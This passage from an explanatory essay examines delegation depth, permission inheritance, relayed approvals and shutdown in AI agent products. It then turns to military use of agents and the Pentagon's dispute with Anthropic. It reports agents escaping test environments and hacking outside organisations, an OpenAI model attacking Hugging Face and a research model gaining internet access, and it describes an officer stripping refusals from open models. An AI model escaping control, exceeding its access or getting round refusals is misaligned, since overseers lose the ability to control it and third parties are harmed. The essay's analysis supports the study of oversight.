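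Newer models will probably make fewer of the programming and formatting errors that worsened the results of Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek. Omitted requirements may be harder to fix, because the orchestrator has to predict what another agent will need to know. The studies that found missing details and distorted questions both date from November 2026, so the problem had not disappeared by then. Repeating the depth experiments with current models, equal computing budgets and a count of broken restrictions would show whether a longer chain still reduces the owner's control.

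## Delegation limits in AI agent systems now in use

Software companies have had to set limits on delegation without experimental evidence of what those limits should be. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers, and Claude Code and Codex are programming agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. In all three, an agent can start other agents, and the rules for doing so changed during 2026.

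### How many levels each product allows

Codex and OpenClaw both count the main agent, the one the user talks to, as level 0. A limit of 1 therefore allows two handovers, from the user to the main agent and from the main agent to a sub-agent.

Codex limits delegation to a depth of 1 by default, according to OpenAI's *Subagents*. Its sub-agents came out of preview on 16 March 2026, as Willison noted at the time in *Use subagents and custom agents in Codex*. In an earlier version, a sub-agent could start others without limit, according to Vaughan (2026) in *Codex CLI MultiAgentV2*.

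Claude Code's sub-agents could not start other sub-agents until 9 June 2026. Claude Fast's *Claude Code Nested Subagents*, a blog post from a company that sells add-ons for the product, reports that a new version then allowed up to five levels. Anthropic's documentation still gave the old rule in three places, so anyone who relied on it would have thought the chain ended after two handovers.

OpenClaw also allows five levels, and only agents at levels 1 to 4 can start others. OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* lists five as both the default and the maximum, so users get the deepest chain unless they lower the setting. CoderClaw, apparently a modified copy of OpenClaw, had a default of 1 in February, which suggests that OpenClaw's own default was much lower at the start of the year.

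| Product | Date | Levels of sub-agents | Handovers from the user to the deepest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoderClaw | February 2026 | 1 by default | 2 |
| Codex | May 2026 | 1 by default | 2 |
| Claude Code | June 2026 | Up to 5 | 6 |
| OpenClaw | Late 2026 | 5 by default | 6 |

### How five levels become 3,906 agents

By default, each OpenClaw agent can have five active children. If the main agent starts five sub-agents, each of those starts five more, and this continues for five levels, the total is

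1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,906 agents.

Four-fifths of them are at the bottom. The next table shows how the total depends on both settings.

| Active children per agent | Levels of sub-agents | Most agents active at once, including the first |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 6 |
| 5 | 2 | 31 |
| 5 | 4 | 781 |
| 5 | 5 | 3,906 |
| 2 | 5 | 63 |
| 20 (the highest setting) | 5 | 3,368,421 |

The last figure is unlikely to be reached in practice, because the user's computer, budget or model supplier would reach its limit first. Another default lets only eight of an agent's children run at the same time, but OpenClaw also applies that limit to each parent separately instead of making orchestrators share the main agent's allowance. With five children per agent, the limit of eight never takes effect.

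Codex instead limits the number of agent threads open at once, with a default of six. If the cap covers the whole session, a user who raised the depth limit to 5 would get a longer chain but still only six open threads. A shared ledger has the same advantage for limiting spending. Neither product's cap limits the total number of agents that work on a job, because a new agent can start when another finishes.

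In OpenClaw, results travel back up one level at a time, and each agent sees only what its own children report. Five agents therefore combine or rewrite a finding from the lowest level, one after another, before it reaches the user. If each agent preserved 95% of what mattered, the user would receive about 77% of it.

### Cost, safety or neither

According to OpenClaw's documentation, the limit on children is meant to prevent "runaway fan-out" from one orchestrator. Vaughan gives runaway nesting as a reason for the depth limit in Codex. Both reasons could concern safety or cost, since a tree of agents that keeps growing is hard to supervise and expensive. Cost did matter to OpenClaw's developers, who included "reduce subagent token waste" in the title of the change that added nesting controls. Model suppliers usually charge by the token, a piece of text that a model reads or writes.

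If each agent used 10p worth of computation, a full tree would cost £3.10 with two levels and about £391 with five, far more than the price of a £40 kettle that the agents were refunding. A spending limit would control this cost more directly than a depth limit. *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Codex introduced token budgets in June 2026.

OpenClaw raised its default depth limit from 1 to 5, which, with five children per agent, increased the largest possible tree from 6 agents to 3,906. The documentation gives no reason for the higher figure, and neither cost nor safety explains why it is five rather than three or eight. Perhaps users wanted longer chains and the developers thought newer models could handle them. That would be a reasonable commercial decision, but it would not mean that five had been tested as a safety limit.

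Documentation also can't show how often agents reach a limit, how often users override it, or whether it has ever prevented harm. A limit of five levels has little effect if most jobs never go past the second. If many jobs reach the fifth, the limit may stop useful work more often than harmful work. The makers could answer some of these questions from their usage records, but the records would not show what a blocked agent would have done.

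### Who decides to start a sub-agent

In one mode, Codex starts sub-agents only if the user asks for them. According to Vaughan, instructions stored with a project's code can't override this, so an attacker who added a malicious instruction there could not use it to authorise new agents. In the newer "proactive" mode, Codex may start sub-agents whenever it determines they would be useful, within the same limits on depth and threads.

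Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* explains that users can define specialised sub-agents, such as a security reviewer, and that Claude delegates a task to one without being asked when the task fits the sub-agent's description.

The stricter Codex mode is close to the legal rule that a delegate needs the principal's consent to delegate further, but the consent is limited. A shop owner who types "use sub-agents for this" has agreed to delegation without seeing what the main agent will tell the sub-agents to do. In Claude Code, a user who writes the description of a specialised sub-agent gives a form of advance consent, and a vague description may allow more delegation than the user intended.

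### What a sub-agent inherits

OpenClaw passes on tools, logins and memory by three different rules, and the rule for logins is the loosest.

A new sub-agent receives a copy of the requester's tool permissions as they stand at that moment. If somebody later tightens the rules for that person, a sub-agent that is already running generally keeps its old permissions, although system-wide restrictions still apply to it. Changes to the depth limit apply immediately, even to running agents. Lowering the limit stops agents at the new lowest level from starting others, while raising it lets some agents do so that couldn't when they began.

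OpenClaw hardly narrows access to logins when one agent delegates to another. It keeps a set of shared logins that every agent can fall back on, and no setting isolates an agent from them. If the shop owner stored her bank login there, a sub-agent meant only to count kettles could fall back on it. Her only protection would be restrictions on the sub-agent's tools, which might prevent it from making a payment.

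OpenClaw's strictest rule covers private memory. Before giving a sub-agent access, it checks every link in the chain back to the original conversation. If someone resets or removes any agent in that chain, the access ends. An agent also can't gain access by claiming that the owner started it, because the host software records who started each agent. Applying the same kind of check to logins would bring OpenClaw much closer to attenuation with revocation.

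Codex passes the main agent's current permissions to each sub-agent, including any changes the user has made during the session. *OpenAI Codex 中文教程*, an unofficial Chinese version of the manual, says that these permissions override different defaults in a sub-agent's own file. A user who switches off safety prompts for one job may therefore also switch them off for a sub-agent designed to be more cautious. This obeys the attenuation rule, because the sub-agent gets no more authority than the main agent, but it removes the tighter limits that the sub-agent's designer wanted.

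When nobody is available to approve an action, Codex refuses it and returns an error to the parent, which is the safer default. The parent may then look for another way to do the same thing, so the refusal works best if Codex also explains that the action needs a person's consent.

In Claude Code, the built-in sub-agents inherit the parent's permission rules, and most have fewer tools. To keep research fast and cheap, Anthropic starts two of them, Explore and Plan, without the user's standing project instructions. A rule written only in those instructions, such as "ignore the old price list", would not reach them. This probably matters little for an agent that only reads files, unless the parent acts on a report based on the old prices.

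### Approvals that another agent relays

Anthropic's constitution for Claude sets out how the company wants its models to behave, including when one agent tells another that a person has approved something. If the agent relaying the approval lacked the authority to give it, Claude should treat the message as a report that someone approved the action, not as the approval itself. Passing an approval down a chain cannot give anyone more authority to approve. Claude should also check important approvals against other information, especially if the action is harmful or can't be undone.

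Suppose the accounts agent tells the payment agent that the owner has approved a refund of £400. Under the constitution, the payment agent should treat this as a claim that may be true. It could look for the owner's original message, find that she had agreed to only £40, and stop before sending the £400.

The constitution applies the idea of attenuation to consent, but it guides a model's judgement and does not itself block actions. Sun and colleagues found that agents mostly failed to check for a missing approval unless told to, so a developer would need to test whether a model follows the rule in long chains. If the payment agent can see only the accounts agent's message, it can only trust the message, refuse, or ask. An approval tied to the exact payment, as Muruaga's gateway requires, would give it something to check the message against.

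### Stopping thousands of agents

In OpenClaw, cancelling an orchestrator cancels everything below it, and resetting a conversation cancels its unfinished sub-agents. If some sub-agents don't stop, the software reports a failure before it clears the conversation, so the user can check what is still running and try again. OpenClaw's documentation gives no figure for how long a cancellation takes to reach the fifth level.

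OpenAI has run far larger groups of agents. In September 2026 it published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 agents found the solution in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). If all of them worked throughout, that equals about a century of continuous work by one agent.

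The number of agents doesn't show how deep the chain was, since one program could have started all 10,000 directly. Mathematics is also unusually well suited to work at this scale, because a computer can check every step of a finished proof. An agent's mistake can waste time but can't make a false proof pass. Most office work has no such check, and checking a proof wouldn't show whether an agent had done something else along the way, such as contacting an outside computer.

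Later that month, a research model at OpenAI gained limited access to the internet. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. According to its paper *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

Few developers publish such a figure. The 35 seconds is much shorter than the five minutes that passed without an order to stop the *Gettysburg*, but it doesn't include the time it takes to notice a problem and give the order. In 35 seconds, 10,000 agents that each act once every ten seconds would take another 35,000 actions. Stopping a model's output doesn't recall an email it has sent or necessarily end a program it has started.

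*Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) reports that a misconfiguration at Anthropic gave models internet access during tests in which their instructions said they had none, and that three of these tests caused real-world incidents. A limit that exists only in an agent's instructions can differ from the agent's actual access even if no one has overridden it.

### Agents that offer targets to commanders

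The Pentagon is using AI agents to help officers choose targets from intelligence reports. Its Agent Network continuously scans intelligence and operational systems and presents commanders with options within seconds, according to *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, a release from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense). The release states that the network does not select or strike targets by itself and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

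That preserves the commander's formal authority, but real authority, in Aghion and Tirole's sense, depends on what the commander can find out independently. If agents read thousands of reports and offer three targets, the commander can reject all three but may never learn about a fourth option, or about the report that cast doubt on the first. Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* describes how the danger could build up along a chain, with a partly invented intelligence assessment feeding a targeting recommendation that a person approves in seconds and a swarm of drones carries out.

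Supervising the agents is also difficult. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* quotes a Pentagon intelligence security official who was enthusiastic about letting staff build their own agents but expected that governing all of them would be nearly impossible. The official did not work on Agent Network, so the remark concerns the department's agents in general. The same article cites an argument by Vishal Sikka, a former software executive, that language models can't reliably do tasks beyond a certain complexity. The Navier–Stokes result makes that a weak objection to agents as such, but it doesn't address the official's worry, because capable agents can be harder to keep track of than incapable ones.

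US forces have used AI for targeting in war. Kane and Chaudhry's *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026) reports that Central Command used Claude through Maven, a targeting and intelligence platform made by Palantir, during Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran under way by 28 February 2026. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) refers to reports that forces selected more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

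One officer reviewing 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have had about 86 seconds for each, while twenty officers working in parallel would have had nearly half an hour. The total therefore doesn't show that anyone rushed. To judge that, an outsider would need to know how many people reviewed each target, what they looked at and how often they rejected one.

Witnesses at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body, told members of Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough, because AI is taking a larger part in identifying targets and leaves less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their concern was not limited to weapons that fire by themselves. The witnesses listed in the commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) came from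 human rights groups, research institutes and a university. None represented a command that uses these tools, so the hearing was a better source of criticism than of facts about how commanders work. Human Rights Watch, which was represented at the hearing, adds in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) that armed forces are also bringing AI into decisions about how much force to use and how to weigh expected harm to civilians.

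Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that a bill introduced in July would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that isn't AI. Two models may share the same mistake, so a non-AI source would be a useful check, but only if it did not come from an AI summary. The bill is less strict about the decision to fire, which would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". Oversight could mean only the power to veto.

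### Army agents that hunt and respond

Army Cyber Command uses agents to defend the Pentagon's networks. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in 2026 that a small task force had been building agents since April, including some that attack the Army's own systems to test them. Seventeen groups of agents search the network every day. DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'* (2026) quotes Eubank as saying that humans remain responsible for all risk and that the command has "not turned any agents loose". He called the balance a "delicate dance" because agents move much faster than people.

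The Army may not keep that arrangement. Its principal cyber adviser, Brandon Pugh, described a project in which agents would respond to intruders together with a human operator, "or perhaps in the future, even autonomously", according to DefenseScoop. Army Cyber Command also plans to use agents in attacks. For *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, Biddle (2026) obtained documents that the command had circulated to possible contractors about a programme called ECHOTRIBBLE. They describe agents that would find their own way through computer systems and "neutralize" targets.

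Eubank was describing current practice and the documents describe a plan, so they don't contradict each other. But a project that starts with a human operator, and whose documents mention removing that operator later, could hand over authority gradually, as happened with Patriot.

David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the University of Montreal, told Biddle that giving autonomous systems a mandate to neutralise threats is "incredibly dangerous", because AI systems have knowingly attacked computers that were not their intended targets. Krueger founded a group that campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, but his example doesn't depend on that position. DefenseScoop reports that several AI companies have disclosed that their agents broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations, and that an OpenAI model attacked the machine learning company Hugging Face.

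The Army's own researchers share some of the concern. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues), a paper from the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, calls the missing safeguards a "control deficit". This deficit includes technical weaknesses, poor grounds for trust between operators and agents, and insufficient governance.

### Commanding agents as subordinates

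Major Cody Nichols, a US Air Force cyber officer, thinks the armed forces should treat agents as subordinates under a human commander rather than as tools. The commander would state an intent, set limits and test what the agents can do, then trust them to continue when communications fail. Nichols has run dozens of agents this way in his basement since 2023 to search for underpriced computer hardware.

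Nichols holds the commander responsible even for instructions that no human wrote, because an agent has no career to lose and, in law, no guilty mind. He wants the Pentagon to count those instructions and every sub-agent, and to record model versions, orders and human interventions.

Such records would fill a serious gap. Asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the department said it could not determine whether its forces had used AI, according to Tech Policy Press. If it can't determine that, it can't show how often officers rejected AI recommendations or limits stopped bad ones.

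Nichols proposes trial units of ten people, including a lawyer and an officer who certifies the technology, with agents doing everything else. The trials would begin with intelligence and cyber operations and stop short of physical force. He sets no limit on the number of agents or on how many levels deep they can delegate. If one unit ran a delegation tree as large as OpenClaw's defaults allow, each person would supervise about 390 agents. A named commander would then have a strong reason to be careful but little ability to check the agents' work. This is close to the arrangement Tomašev and colleagues warn against, in which a person is in the chain mainly to take the blame.

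His plan for lost communications is also more permissive than the Pentagon's rule that semi-autonomous weapons may not choose new targets after losing contact. That leeway may be reasonable for agents that gather intelligence, but it is harder to defend for a cyber attack, where an agent that misreads its orders could damage a hospital's computers before anyone regained contact.

Nichols recognises that agents running the same model can fail together, and he wants units to control their own models so that they can find and correct a shared flaw. He also removes the refusals that developers build into open models, because they interfere with his missions, and then tests the models again. He suggests that military engineers could do the same while training the models on the law of war. Removing refusals is in tension with his view that a subordinate, unlike a tool, can choose to break a rule,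 and it conflicts with Torges's argument that a chain needs someone who can refuse an illegal order. Training on the law of war might restore that ability, but someone would have to test whether it had.

Nichols admits that running agents in his basement is different from fighting a war. When his agents fail, he loses his own money, and nobody else audits the results. His experience is some evidence that one person can direct dozens of agents on a narrow, forgiving task, but not on the tasks Krueger's objection concerns, where one mistaken target could do lasting damage.

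### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A company that supplies an AI model can also limit what the model does, whoever gives the orders. Early in 2026 Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) explains that the company objected to weapons that select and engage targets without human involvement. The Pentagon refused the restrictions, and on 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The department soon signed an agreement with OpenAI that allowed "any lawful use".

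The Pentagon and Anthropic both had reasonable worries about who controls a delegate. A commander who relies on a model may not want its supplier to be able to change or withdraw it during a war. Nichols raises this concern about any model that runs on a supplier's computers, because its agents answer to both the unit and the company. Anthropic worried that a customer could give Claude authority that the company thought no current model should have. An agreement on "any lawful use" removes the supplier's limit and leaves only the law and the Pentagon's own policy, which officials can change more easily. Human Rights Watch thinks a Pentagon memo in January had already dropped the requirement for appropriate human judgement. Nichols reports that a presidential memorandum in June ordered a rewrite of Directive 3000.09.

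Hegseth's position was partly about speed. He told senators that AI brings an advantage in "targeting cycles", among other things, and that the United States has to stay ahead (Lee, 2026, *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*).

Hegseth's order did not take Claude out of use immediately. Central Command used Claude in the Epic Fury campaign, which was under way by the next day. Replacing a model that other systems depend on takes time, even when the head of the department revokes its authority.

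In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.
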